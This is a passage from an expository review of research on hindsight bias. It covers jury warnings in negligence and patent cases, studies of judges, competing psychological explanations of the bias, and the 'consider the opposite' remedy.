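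A trial may also encourage people to assign blame in a way that a planning hearing does not. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the trial groups also gave higher probabilities of a flood, which suggests that they saw the risk itself differently. But participants may have chosen their verdict first and then a number to fit it. Among participants who reached the same verdict, knowing about the flood made little difference to the probability they gave. Those who found the precaution necessary gave an average of 15.9 per cent at the hearing and 17.8 per cent at the trials, and those who did not gave 7.0 and 6.5 per cent.

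Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that participants may have missed the warning in a long recording, or heard it without thinking of other outcomes, since nobody required them to name any. The unwarned trial group rated the city's lawyer's performance higher than the foresight group rated that of his counterpart at the hearing, even though the trial group sided against him more often.

### Obvious inventions

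Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested an instruction against hindsight in patent cases. As Lunney and Johnson describe it, law students read roughly a page about a technical problem and the existing technology, based on one of two real patent disputes. In one, the problem was how to teach baseball pitchers without individual coaching, and the inventor marked finger positions on the ball. In the other, the problem was how to make fishing lures taste salty, and the inventor mixed salt into the plastic.

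Among students who did not know the solution, 24 per cent thought a solution to the baseball problem would have been obvious, compared with 76 per cent of those who had read about the marked ball. For the lure, the figures were 23 and 59 per cent. 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006) quotes a passage in which Mandel adds that participants who knew the solution and found an invention obvious were more confident in their answer than those who did not know the solution.

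Mandel also tested an instruction based on ones that courts use. It told participants to avoid hindsight and to decide whether the solution was obvious without considering what it was or that the inventor had found it. This did not reduce the bias. Taken literally, the instruction is impossible to follow, since nobody can decide whether a marked baseball was obvious without thinking about a marked baseball. The law requires people to imagine facing the problem before anyone had thought of the answer, but the instruction does not explain how.

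Lunney and Johnson doubt that bias explains the whole difference between the groups. The uninformed students had to judge whether a solution was obvious, including whether one existed at all, while the informed students judged a particular solution. Both groups also had very little information. In a real trial, they would have heard about the inventor's failed attempts and how the earlier technology fitted together. Without such evidence, a reader who knows nothing about fishing lures may reasonably treat the solution as a clue to how hard the problem was.

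They also think some use of hindsight is good for patent law. If patents are meant to encourage work that nobody would otherwise do, it makes sense to consider how difficult an invention turned out to be as well as how difficult it looked beforehand. They see more danger in using the finished invention as a guide to earlier technology, so that only the helpful pieces stand out.

These objections make it hard to say how large the bias was. They matter less for the test of the instruction, which compares informed students who received it with informed students who did not. But if part of the effect of knowing the outcome comes from sensible inference, even a perfect instruction should not remove all of that effect.

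The federal appeals court that hears patent cases had another safeguard against hindsight. It treated a combination of old ideas as obvious only if something would have suggested combining them. In *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007), Mandel could not show that this rule reduced the bias as its supporters claimed, although he thought it might help with complex inventions. The Supreme Court loosened the appeals court's approach that same year in *KSR v. Teleflex*. Lunney and Johnson explain that the decision let courts find inventions obvious in more circumstances.

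### Trial judges

Trial judges know the legal rules and have practice in setting information aside, for example when they exclude evidence, but this does not generally seem to protect them from hindsight bias. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including hindsight bias, and found all five. The judges did somewhat better than laypeople on two of the errors, but not on hindsight bias. The study did not test a warning, so it shows only that legal training and experience are not enough to prevent the bias.

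Trial judges do better on at least one kind of question. In 2011 the same three researchers reported that trial judges' rulings on whether a police search was legal were not detectably affected by whether it had uncovered evidence. By contrast, in a 1989 study by Casper, Benedict and Perry, which Kamin and Rachlinski describe, mock jurors were more sympathetic to a man suing the police over a search when it had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence against him. One possible reason is that the law on searches has many detailed rules, which trial judges can apply without relying much on their own sense of how likely the police were to find something.

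Negligence law offers less guidance of this kind. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes a study that describes the earlier evidence on trial judges in negligence cases as "sparse and mixed", while the evidence for students and potential jurors is clear. The title suggests that the study found the bias in trial judges too. Conklin cites *Hindsight bias and law*, a review by Giroux, Coburn and colleagues, for the view that trial judges may respond less than jurors to attempts to correct the bias.

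### Instructions that worked

Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002), in *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, had more success with cases about auditors. Jurors might have to judge an auditor who approved a company's accounts and missed a fraud, and knowing about the fraud makes them judge more harshly. A simple warning about this helped only slightly. Two stronger instructions reduced the effect significantly. One stressed that it is wrong to use the outcome, and the other stressed how serious the decision was.

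Conklin reproduces some of the wording. The simple warning defined hindsight bias and mentioned that researchers had found it in jurors' evaluations of auditors. A stronger version added that jurors know things the auditor could not have known, such as that a recession would deepen, and that using that knowledge is "certainly inappropriate and unfair".

It is surprising that the instruction about seriousness worked, because Fischhoff had told his participants that their answers were extremely important, and this had no effect. But Clarkson and colleagues measured how people rated the auditor's judgment, which is closer to a measure of outcome bias than of hindsight bias. Jurors who hear that it is unfair to count the outcome against an auditor can rate the auditor more favorably and still believe that anyone would have seen the fraud coming.

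Conklin's own experiment is more directly about hindsight. He thought that earlier instructions had failed because they came after people had read the case and the bias had already taken hold. In 2021 he recruited 132 Americans through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and gave each one of two short cases. In one, a speaker at a political rally urged the crowd to "use any means necessary", and the next day people who had been there killed two congressmen. In the other, a student played a prank on his roommate with a fake gun, and the roommate's grandfather, who was with him, had a heart attack.

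Half of the participants first read a warning that it would be difficult to estimate how likely the defendant's actions were to cause injury, because people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened. The warning included a request to view the facts as someone who did not know the outcome would.

The average estimate was 56.0 per cent without the warning and 41.9 per cent with it. The difference was statistically significant for the two cases combined (p = 0.007). Conklin also reports a significant reduction in each case separately, but he used a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the reduction in the prank case would be significant (p = 0.018, compared with p = 0.073 in the rally case).

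Conklin had no foresight group, so his results cannot show how much of the bias the warning removed. If people who did not know the outcome would have said 30 per cent on average, the warning removed about half of the bias. If they would have said 50 per cent, the warned group overcorrected by 8 points. Participants who have just read that people overestimate may choose a lower number without looking at the facts differently.

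### Did the timing make the difference?

The experiments differ in several ways besides timing. The table follows Conklin's account of when Mandel's and Clarkson's instructions came.

| Study | When the warning came | Main message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamin and Rachlinski | Before the testimony and again at the end | Think of other ways events could have gone | No detectable benefit |
| Mandel | After the case | Do not consider the solution | No detectable benefit |
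| Clarkson and colleagues, simple version | After the case | Jurors are prone to this bias | Weak benefit |
| Clarkson and colleagues, stronger version | After the case | Using the outcome is wrong and unfair | Significant benefit |
| Conklin | Before the case | People overestimate, so read as if you did not know | Significant benefit |

Timing alone does not explain these results. The stronger instruction to jurors in the auditor cases came late and still worked. Kamin and Rachlinski's warning failed, although part of it came before the testimony. Conklin argues that earlier studies gave their warnings too late, but he quotes only the closing part of Kamin and Rachlinski's.

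His idea might still be right in a narrower form, in which a warning has to come before people learn what happened. In the flood experiment, participants already knew the outcome when the warning began, because the trial judge had just described the accident. But Conklin's own warning told participants that an injury had occurred, though not what kind. It would also be hard to warn real jurors any earlier, since they almost always learn of the bad outcome before they hear the evidence, according to the trial consultants' magazine The Jury Expert.

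The wording may matter more. Conklin told participants which way people err, and Clarkson and colleagues, in their stronger instruction, explained why using the outcome is unfair. Kamin and Rachlinski did neither. They asked people to imagine alternatives, which takes more effort. But Fischhoff also explained which way people err in his long 1976 warning, and it did not help, so clear wording is not enough either.

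The comparison groups also differed. In the flood experiment, even the unwarned jurors were told to rely only on what the city knew at the time. Conklin's unwarned participants received no such instruction. His 14 points therefore include any benefit of asking people to disregard the outcome, while Kamin and Rachlinski measured only what a warning adds to that request.

Conklin's cases were also only a paragraph or two long, so participants answered soon after reading the warning. Jurors in a real trial might have to remember it for days. His participants estimated a likelihood instead of reaching a verdict. Under the rule in the flood case, which set the limit at 10 per cent, a juror whose estimate fell from 56 to 42 per cent would still find the city negligent.

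These experiments therefore do not show that timing caused the difference in results. A proper test of timing would give the same warning to some people before a case and to others after it, and compare both groups with people who receive no warning and with a foresight group. None of these experiments did that.

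## Why warnings fail: four explanations

Fischhoff's long warning didn't help people answering quiz questions, while Conklin's much shorter one lowered people's estimates. To understand such differences, we need to know why knowing an answer distorts judgment, and psychologists have proposed four explanations. In three of them, people cannot fully ignore the answer because it has changed how they interpret the evidence, what comes to mind when they think back, or how easy the material feels. In the fourth, people could ignore the answer but choose to use it because they think it makes them more accurate. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and a warning that works against one cause may not work against another.

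### The outcome changes what the evidence means

Suppose someone reads a file of facts that point in different directions and then learns how the case ended. The reader looks for causes and gives more weight to the few facts that explain the ending. Facts that pointed elsewhere start to look unimportant. If a researcher then asks what the file suggested before the reader knew the ending, the reader can only consult the new interpretation, because the old one no longer exists. Fischhoff's students may have done something like this when they rated the officers' caution as more relevant after hearing that the British had won.

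Roese and Vohs divide this reinterpretation into two processes. In knowledge updating, which is quick and automatic, a new fact strengthens whatever in memory agrees with it. In sensemaking, which takes more thought, people work out a causal story that leads to the outcome. They cite an experiment in which Louie told people that a company's shares had either risen or fallen and recorded their thoughts, which leaned towards the result they had heard. In another experiment, Carli had people read about a romantic encounter, which in one version ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that version misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending, while the others remembered a more typical date.

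Carli's result is good evidence for reinterpretation because people's memory of the evidence had changed, along with any opinion they had of it. It is less clear how much of this happens when people can check the evidence instead of relying on memory.

The bias also tends to be larger when an outcome has a straightforward causal explanation. A surprising outcome can increase it too, but only if people manage to explain the surprise.

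Roese and Vohs argue that imagining a different outcome can strengthen hindsight bias as well as weaken it. Thinking that an athlete could have won makes her defeat seem less inevitable, but thinking that she would have won if she had trained harder can make it seem more inevitable, because it supplies a cause. This may help explain why the warning in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood case failed. The trial judge asked participants to think of ways the flood might not have happened, and an obvious one was for the city to hire a bridge operator. Participants who thought of that had imagined a different outcome, but they had also found a reason to blame the city.

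If reinterpretation is the main cause of the bias, warning people about it should not help much. A reader who fully believes the warning still has only the new interpretation to work from, and would have to build a different one from the evidence.

### People rebuild a forgotten judgment around the answer

Another explanation is that people who forget what they used to think have to work it out again, and the answer they now know influences the attempt. The most detailed version is a computer model called SARA (Selective Activation and Reconstructive Anchoring), which Pohl, Eisenhauer and Hardt published in 2003. *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias* (Blank and Nestler, 2007) compares it with two other models.

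In SARA, a person answers a question by drawing a sample of related facts and impressions from memory. The draw is partly random, but items with stronger links to whatever the person is thinking about come up more often. Learning the answer can strengthen the links to impressions that agree with it. The answer can also act as a cue later, bringing those impressions to mind when the person tries to recall their earlier estimate.

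Suppose someone's impressions of a piano suggest 50, 60, 70 and 85 keys, and each is equally likely to come to mind. The person's estimates will average about 66. The person then learns that a piano has 88 keys, which makes the impression that suggests 85 three times as likely to come to mind as each of the others. The average rises to 72.5, even if the person sincerely tries to ignore the 88.

This account explains why time and written notes affect the bias, since someone who can still retrieve their original estimate doesn't need to rebuild it. *Auditory Hindsight Bias* (Higham, Neil and Bernstein, 2017) describes a study by Blank and colleagues in which people predicted political parties' shares of the vote and tried to remember their predictions after the election. The remembered figures had shifted towards the result, and the shift was larger for people who had predicted ten weeks before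 the election than for those who had predicted six to ten days before. The students in Constance who had written down their reasons also showed less bias.

But forgetting cannot be the whole cause. Roese and Vohs conclude that the bias comes less from failing to retrieve the old judgment than from changes in the knowledge people use to rebuild it. In the hypothetical design, people have no earlier judgment to forget. SARA can still apply to the impressions they draw on, but it is then hard to distinguish from reinterpretation. Some of the shift in memory studies may also come from repetition rather than from the answer. Hertwig, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1997), in *The Reiteration Effect in Hindsight Bias*, argue that merely repeating a statement makes people more confident that it is true.

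If people rebuild their judgments in this way, a warning at the moment of recall comes too late, since they cannot tell which impressions the answer brought to mind. A record of their original estimate would help them more.

### Ease passes for obviousness

Knowing the answer also makes a problem feel easier. Psychologists call this ease of processing "fluency". According to the fluency explanation, people notice the ease but attribute it to the problem itself rather than to having seen the solution, so they expect other people to find the problem easy too. Kelley and Jacoby made a related argument in 1996, that people judge how hard a question is for others partly from their own experience of answering it.

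Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017), in *A 'curse of knowledge' in the absence of knowledge?*, contrast two explanations of the curse of knowledge. One is that people fail to suppress what they know. The other is that people mistake the source of fluency. Familiar items come to mind easily, and people take this as a sign that their peers know them too. In three experiments with 359 undergraduates, they found that this mistake is enough to produce the curse of knowledge. The result does not rule out failed suppression as a cause in other cases.

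Higham and colleagues tested the fluency explanation with spoken words. In their first experiment, 23 students heard muffled words and estimated how many people out of 100 could identify each one. On some trials, the students had just heard the same word clearly. The instructions emphasised that the 100 people would not have heard the clear version and that students should disregard it in their estimates. Even so, the estimates averaged 48 when students had heard the clear word and 40 when they had not.

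Just before each muffled word, everyone also heard another word that was either related in meaning, such as "reflect" before "mirror", or unrelated. When students had not heard the muffled words clearly first, they identified 57 per cent of them after a related word and 12 per cent after an unrelated one. If the bias comes from a feeling of ease, hearing the clear version should increase it most when the muffled word would otherwise be hard to make out. The bias was indeed larger after unrelated words.

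A student who deliberately used the clear version might show the same pattern, because the clear version adds little once a related word has revealed the answer. The result therefore supports the fluency explanation but does not rule out deliberate use.

In their second experiment, 35 students estimated what other people would hear, while 31 tried to remember ratings they had given earlier in the session. The estimates again showed a larger bias after unrelated words, but the remembered ratings did not. Higham and colleagues conclude that hindsight bias arises through fluency when people judge for others and through reconstruction when they try to remember. If they are right, a method that reduces the bias in one task may fail in the other.

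Other evidence comes from varying how easy an explanation feels. Roese and Vohs describe experiments by Sanna, Schwarz and colleagues in which people gave either two reasons for what had happened, which is easy, or ten, which is hard. People who gave two showed more hindsight bias, although those who gave ten had produced more arguments for the outcome. The difference disappeared when the experimenters encouraged people to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

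The effect of the remark about lighting suggests that a useful warning might tell people that the problem seems easy because they have seen the answer, and that this feeling is poor evidence of how hard the problem is. However, the remark removed only the effect of listing few or many reasons, so a similar one might not remove the whole bias.

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, doubt that fluency explains much. In their first experiment, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times, answering each one, seeing the correct answer, and estimating how many other students would know it without studying it. As they learned the answers, their estimates became too high and they got worse at telling easy questions from hard ones.

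Tullis and Feder then used a fitted model to compare the weight students gave their own experience (whether they had answered correctly and how quickly) with the ideal weight, based on how well that experience predicted the question's difficulty for others. The students' weight fell from about 0.57 in the first round to 0.30 in the third, while the ideal weight fell from about 0.48 to 0.29. By the third round, students were relying on their own experience about as much as they should have, yet their estimates had become worse.

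Tullis and Feder conclude that people who know the answers lack good clues about what others know. Getting people to rely less on their own knowledge did not make their estimates of what others knew more accurate. Warning people to distrust how easy something feels is therefore not enough, because they also need a better basis for their estimates. The students in the study had learned the answers minutes earlier and could easily see why they knew them. People who learned something long ago may find it harder to recognise that their knowledge is unusual.

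### People use the answer because they think it helps

The explanations so far assume that people try to disregard the answer. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally "Biased"*, argue that many do not try. Their first study used a version of Fischhoff's question about the British and the Gurkhas. They asked participants whether knowing the correct answer would help them predict how people without it would respond. According to Chicago Booth Review's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* (2019), 73 per cent thought it would.

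The second study used the company earnings task from the research on the curse of knowledge. Participants read about two fictional people who had to estimate what uninformed forecasters would predict. One of the two had extra information about the company, and most participants thought that person would do better. In a blog post about the paper, *Intentionally Biased* (2019), Dietvorst and Simonsohn report that about 70 per cent of participants across the two studies thought the information would help. If people believe this, asking them to be accurate may encourage them to use the answer.

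These studies measured what people thought of the information, so a third study tested whether people's intentions matched their behaviour. Before predicting how another person would answer a multiple-choice question, participants said whether they would use the correct answer if they had it. Dietvorst and Simonsohn then gave the answer to a random selection of them. Only participants who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias.

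Chance decided who saw the answer, so the study gives good evidence that seeing it affected people who were willing to use it. The study gives weaker evidence that the others stayed unbiased because of their intentions. Intentions were not randomly assigned, and those who declined the answer may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful. Saying in advance that they would not use it may also have made them try harder to ignore it.

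The fourth study, with 571 participants, tested whether persuasion could change what people did. The participants were mock jurors in the trial of a man accused of killing his ex-wife and a male neighbour. The evidence was weak except for an intercepted phone call in which he confessed. In an earlier study, Kassin and Sommers had found that many jurors disregarded such a call when the trial judge said the recording was unreliable. But jurors voted guilty more often when the trial judge excluded it because the police had no warrant.

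Dietvorst and Simonsohn found the same difference. They also found that fewer jurors voted guilty when the trial judge explained what could follow from allowing searches without a warrant. More detailed explanations had a larger effect, according to Chicago Booth Review.

This is encouraging for warnings, but the jurors had a different task from people in a hindsight experiment. A juror can believe the confession and still acquit, because the law excludes it. Someone estimating how likely a flood had seemed beforehand has to keep the flood from influencing a belief, and a good argument for doing so may not be enough. Clarkson's stronger instruction in the auditor cases had a similar advantage, because it was also given to jurors deciding a verdict.

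#### People who want information that harms them

*Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) examined whether people know when information will hurt their predictions. In the first experiment, 14 students had ten minutes to solve a puzzle. Another 99 predicted how long a solver would take, and about half of them knew the solution. The predictors earned one cent per second predicted, but nothing if the solver finished sooner than predicted.

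People who knew the solution expected solvers to take 216 seconds on average, and people who did not know it expected 281. The solvers, including those who ran out of time, took an average of 422 seconds. Both groups guessed too low, and knowing the solution made the error larger. The informed group also earned less ($1.46 against $1.77), although this difference was only marginally significant.

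A further 53 students chose whether their own payment would depend on an informed or an uninformed predictor. Thirty-three (62 per cent) chose an informed one, which is not clearly different from an even split in so small a group. But the students expected informed predictors to earn significantly more in the statistical sense, an average of $3.43 against $2.77.

The second experiment put a price on the information. Sixty-six business students watched clips that switched between two almost identical pictures. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow disappeared. Only 20 per cent of students who did not know what changed spotted it. Students could earn up to $10 for accurately guessing this percentage. Their average guess was 30 per cent when they did not know the change and 58 per cent when the instructions revealed it.

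For one of the three clips, students could open an envelope to learn the change if they gave up a 50-cent bonus. Nineteen of the 66 (29 per cent) opened it. They guessed 55 per cent on average, and none earned anything for their guesses. Those who left the envelope closed guessed 35 per cent and earned an average of $1.49.

These choices fit the idea that people use information because they value it. But they do not show that the bias is voluntary, since people can be wrong about the value of information and also be unable to ignore it. Most students also did not buy the information. If only the 29 per cent who would pay for it had been biased by it, each would have had to raise their guess by almost 100 points to produce the average rise of 28, which is hardly possible. If about 70 per cent were willing to use it for free, as in Dietvorst and Simonsohn's studies, a rise of 40 points each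 would be enough.

The belief that more information helps is sometimes right. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that a surprising answer to a trivia question can tell people that few others will know it. Their own puzzles had the opposite effect, because a solution that requires a flash of insight looks obvious once people have seen it. Tullis and Feder found that seeing the answers to trivia questions increased people's overestimates of how many others would know them by about 6 points, but also made people better at ranking the questions by difficulty. Someone who wants the answer to help judge difficulty therefore has a good reason, but needs to correct for the general overestimate.

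### Is it that people cannot, or that they will not?

Salmen and colleagues tested whether people who have just shown hindsight bias can also give an unbiased answer. They gave 90 students short descriptions of scientific studies, each with two possible results. In one study, researchers treated a hurricane with a chemical, and the hurricane became either stronger or weaker. The instructions explained how judgments in hindsight typically differ from those in foresight, so every participant had received a form of warning.

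In one study, students first saw the actual result and tried to answer as if they did not know it. On average, they gave that result a probability of 58.85 per cent. Students who had not seen the result gave it 49.83 per cent, so the bias appeared despite the warning. The first group then saw the same description again without the result and were asked not to use what they had learned on the previous page. Their average fell to 49.22 per cent.

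People still knew the outcome after turning the page, so if that knowledge had made an unbiased answer impossible, their second estimates should have stayed high. Salmen and colleagues think that people respond to what the experimenter seems to want. Printing the result beside the question makes it look relevant, even when the instructions ask people to ignore it. Leaving it out suggests that they should now answer without using it.

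The matching averages do not establish that students recovered their earlier ignorance, because students who simply moved their number back towards the middle would have given much the same answer. The two probabilities had to add up to 100 per cent, so 50 per cent is a natural answer for anyone who decides to claim no knowledge, and the uninformed students happened to average almost exactly 50. The informed students knew from the instructions which way hindsight distorts judgments, and the repeated question may have suggested that the experimenters wanted a different answer.

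A harder test would use outcomes that uninformed people do not rate near 50 per cent. If the foresight group gave the true outcome 20 per cent and informed people also returned to 20 per cent, the informed people would have done more than shift their estimates towards 50 per cent. It would also help to ask which facts they found relevant, because someone who has only lowered their estimate should still favour the facts that fit the outcome.

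A follow-up two weeks later gives some reason to suspect a discount. Sixty-four of the students judged the studies again without seeing the results. Their estimates averaged 54.22 per cent where their last answer had been a foresight judgment and 63.16 per cent where it had been a hindsight judgment, so the foresight answer had a lasting benefit. But estimates averaged only 42.96 per cent for studies that students said were new to them. The results they had learned still seemed to raise their estimates by about 11 points, even after a successful correction.

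Salmen and colleagues also dispute that people use the outcome deliberately. They asked students whether each of their judgments was closer to a typical foresight or hindsight judgment. The replies depended on the order of the tasks and hardly at all on whether the outcome was on the page, even though its presence strongly affected the students' estimates. People who had used the outcome deliberately should have known when they were doing so. But people can choose to use information without knowing how much it changes their answers, so this is stronger evidence against full awareness than against deliberate choice.

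The traders in the curse of knowledge market may have been able to ignore the true earnings, even though they remained biased when it cost them money. People who think that information improves their predictions will use it more when they are paid for accuracy, and Dietvorst and Simonsohn suggest that participants in the original experiment did this. Knowing that the forecasters had not seen the earnings would not necessarily have changed the participants' minds, because they may have thought the earnings showed what a sensible forecaster would have predicted.

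Feedback should help if such a mistaken belief is the cause. In the third experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, 59 students chose six times between being paid like an informed guesser and being paid like an uninformed one. From the third round, they also learned how many people had spotted the change in the pictures. The share choosing the informed guesser, which cost ten cents extra, fell from 32 per cent in the third round to 19 per cent in the last. In a small auction described in the same paper, most of Camerer's 18 participants initially offered money for harmful information, but very few did after four rounds.

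People can therefore learn that information is harmful to them. These experiments did not test whether they can then keep it from influencing their judgments, since the students in the last one only chose whose guesses to rely on. Feedback did not reduce the bias of the Chicago students who had to make the estimates themselves. Tullis and Feder also cite an accounting study by Kennedy, in which rewards and penalties meant to make people ignore their own knowledge did not reduce the bias.

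A better experiment would first convince people that the answer makes their predictions worse, check that they believe it, and then pay them for accuracy. If the bias disappeared, most of it must have been voluntary. If it remained, that would mean people can't ignore the answer even when they want to. The evidence so far suggests that part of the bias depends on what people think they should do with the answer, and that part remains when they try to ignore it.

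### Which warnings should work

A general warning that hindsight bias exists gives people no method for correcting it. Each explanation points to a more specific message.

| Cause of the bias | Warning that should help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation of the evidence | Build a specific case for another outcome | Asking mock jurors to imagine other outcomes did not help, but nobody required them to name any |
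| Reconstruction of a forgotten judgment | Before seeing the answer, write down an estimate and the reasons for it | Written reasons reduced the bias in recalled estimates from about 12 to 3 per cent |
| Ease mistaken for obviousness | Remember that this feels easy because you have seen the answer | Blaming the room's lighting removed the effect of listing few or many reasons |
| Deliberate use of the answer | Using the answer will make your judgment worse, for these reasons | An explanation of why evidence was inadmissible changed mock jurors' verdicts |

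Fischhoff's 1976 warning combined parts of several of these messages, including the advice to look for reasons in favour of the wrong answer. If the bias arose only because people deliberately used the answer, telling them that it misleads them should have reduced the bias, provided they believed it. The warning's failure is easier to understand if people also needed to construct an alternative view, because they read the advice to look for reasons but did not have to write any down.

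Even when a warning persuades people to discount the answer, they may know that their estimates are too high without knowing by how much, as may have happened with Conklin's participants. Working through the evidence for another outcome gives them more to base an adjustment on than a general sense that they should lower the number.

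## Making the case for the other outcome

In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment, the trial judge asked mock jurors to think of ways the flood might not have happened, but did not require them to name any. In other studies, participants had to explain how an experiment could have produced the opposite result, or why a patient's symptoms might fit a disease the patient did not have. Psychologists call this "considering the opposite". It gives people something to weigh against the outcome they know, which a warning that their judgment is distorted does not.

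Roese and Vohs describe making the case for the other outcome as a consistently effective remedy for hindsight bias. But in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* (1980), Fischhoff thought that arguing against the inevitability of an outcome worked better than a warning but still seemed inadequate. He suggested also going back to records from before the event, such as transcripts of the information that reached the American command at Pearl Harbor.

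### Why it might help

Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by pushing the losing forces into the background. Readers who know an outcome may similarly neglect the facts that favored the other one. A student who has heard that the British beat the Gurkhas has little reason to think about the rough ground or the Gurkhas' bravery. If someone asks how the Gurkhas could have won, the student has to go back to those details.

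According to Roese and Vohs, the exercise counteracts the bias in two ways. It brings to mind facts that fit other outcomes, which people hadn't recalled when they learned the actual one. It also stops people from settling on the first cause they think of. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can see that the future depends on many interacting causes, but look back on a past event as if one or a few causes led straight to it.

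The piano example shows how the first process might work. Learning the true number of keys made an impression of 85 three times as likely to come to mind as 50, 60 or 70, which raised the average estimate from about 66 to 72.5. Suppose the person now has to say why a piano might have far fewer keys, and this makes 50 three times as likely to come to mind too. The average then falls to about 67, close to the original 66.

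The average in this example is nearly right, but the person now thinks mostly of the two extremes, which they didn't do before. The exercise also gives people no way to know when to stop. If the impression of 50 became six times as likely to come to mind, instead of three times, the average would fall to about 62, well below the original estimate.

The remedy might also work without restoring any evidence. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways this could happen. People considering two opposing possibilities may choose an answer between them. Or the effort of explaining another outcome may make people feel less certain, so they choose an answer near the middle of the scale.

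These accounts make different predictions about outcomes that seemed unlikely beforehand. In the earlier patient-file example, uninformed readers gave a complication a 30 per cent chance and informed readers gave it 42 per cent. If the exercise makes informed readers consider the evidence they had neglected, their estimate should fall towards 30 per cent. If it only makes them unsure, their estimate should rise towards 50 per cent, and the bias would grow.

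Explaining something can also create a belief in it. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1980 study by Anderson, Lepper and Ross in which people explained data suggesting either that taking risks helps firefighters or that it harms them. They kept believing the conclusion even after learning that the data were fake. If arguing for the other outcome works in this way, it would add a bias toward that outcome without removing the original bias.

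### Explaining the opposite result

Slovic and Fischhoff tested the remedy in 1977 with scientific results, which people often dismiss as obvious after hearing them. Participants read the design of an experiment. Those who learned the result found it less surprising, and thought it more likely to occur again, than those who considered it only as a possibility. When informed participants also had to explain how the experiment could have had the opposite result, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

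It is hard to tell how much of the reduction was due to the exercise, because the groups in each experiment considered different numbers of results. According to Munnich and colleagues, uninformed participants in the first experiment considered two opposite results, while informed participants considered only the actual one. In the second experiment, informed participants considered both results and uninformed participants considered only one. Comparing groups that considered the same number of results therefore means pairing groups from different experiments. In those comparisons, the bias was smaller when both groups had considered two results than when both had considered one.

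This also complicates the basic finding, since uninformed participants in the first experiment may have been less sure of the actual result partly because they had also thought about its opposite. The successful replication by Chen and colleagues covered only that experiment, so it did not test the remedy.

Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Participants read about four published studies, including one on television and language delay in young children. One group explained why the actual result might occur, without knowing that it had. A second group learned the result and explained it. A third read the result with a ready-made explanation. Everyone then explained a different result, and rated how surprising the actual one was and how likely it was to occur again.

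Knowing the result made little difference to how surprising people found it or how likely they thought it was to recur. Among the online workers, the uninformed group was the most surprised by all four results, but the three groups' surprise differed significantly for only one. Among the students, surprise did not differ significantly for any result. The groups' ratings of how likely a result was to recur differed significantly in one of eight comparisons, which concerned whether students should change their answers in a test. The uninformed group's average rating was 2.64 on a five-point scale, against 3.19 for those who had learned the result and explained it.

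Munnich and colleagues suspect that explaining a different result removed the bias. If so, a teacher or journalist could do a lot to reduce it by asking people how the opposite could have happened. But every participant explained a different result, so there was no comparison group to show how large the bias would have been otherwise. The uninformed group had also just explained the actual result, which may have made it seem more likely to them. The two groups' judgments could then have ended up close together even if the informed participants had not recovered an uninformed view.

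### A reason for every diagnosis

Doctors often review cases whose diagnosis they already know. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, describes a study in which Neal Dawson and colleagues gave four cases to physicians and medical students. The correct diagnosis was ranked first among five possibilities by 30 per cent of those who did not know it, compared with 50 per cent of those who knew it and tried to answer as the original doctor would have.

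In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes and colleagues tested a remedy. As Roese and Vohs describe the study, clinicians read about a patient's symptoms and considered competing diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease. They then learned which was correct. Some received no special instructions, while others had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true. Giving reasons reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

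The exercise took little effort, and its instructions were more neutral than Conklin's warning that people overestimate. The clinicians had to support the correct diagnosis as well as the wrong ones, and nobody told them which way to adjust. But a clinician who gives one reason for each of the three diagnoses still gives two reasons for wrong diagnoses and only one for the correct diagnosis. That imbalance alone may lower confidence in the correct diagnosis, whether or not the reasons are good.

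*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites work by Hirt and Markman in which considering any other outcome had benefits similar to those of considering the exact opposite of what happened. It also notes that there is little evidence that the strategy improves clinical reasoning. A method could help people judge an old case fairly without helping them diagnose a new patient correctly, because the tasks are different.

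Davies tried to restore people's earlier viewpoint. The title of his 1987 paper distinguishes "foresight encoding" strategies, which people use before they know the outcome, from "hindsight retrieval" strategies, which they use afterwards. Roese and Vohs list the paper among the cases where considering the opposite succeeded. But in the Davies experiment that Hell and colleagues describe, notes written in advance did not reduce the bias. If both accounts are right, people may also need to think about the alternatives when they make the later judgment.

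The phrase "consistently effective" may still be too strong. The meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues pooled this exercise with other remedies and found no significant benefit overall.

### Why ten reasons can be worse than two

Listing more reasons for another outcome can make it seem less likely. In experiments published in 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked some participants to list two thoughts about how the war between the British and the Gurkhas could have ended differently, and others to list ten. According to Munnich and colleagues, those who listed two thought the other ending more likely, while those who listed ten thought it less likely.

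People can easily think of two arguments for the other outcome, but most are struggling by the seventh or eighth, and they take the struggle as a sign that the outcome was never very plausible. They end up with more arguments for it but believe in it less. This is the fluency effect again, except that the remedy now causes the difficulty. A teacher who tells a class to list every possible alternative could therefore make the actual outcome seem more certain.

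Roese and Vohs advise people to consider no more than two or three alternatives. There is experimental support for two, but it comes from comparing two with ten, which doesn't show at what number the benefit ends. The limit probably also depends on the case. Someone may easily give five reasons when a case has five obvious explanations, but struggle to find even a second reason in another case.

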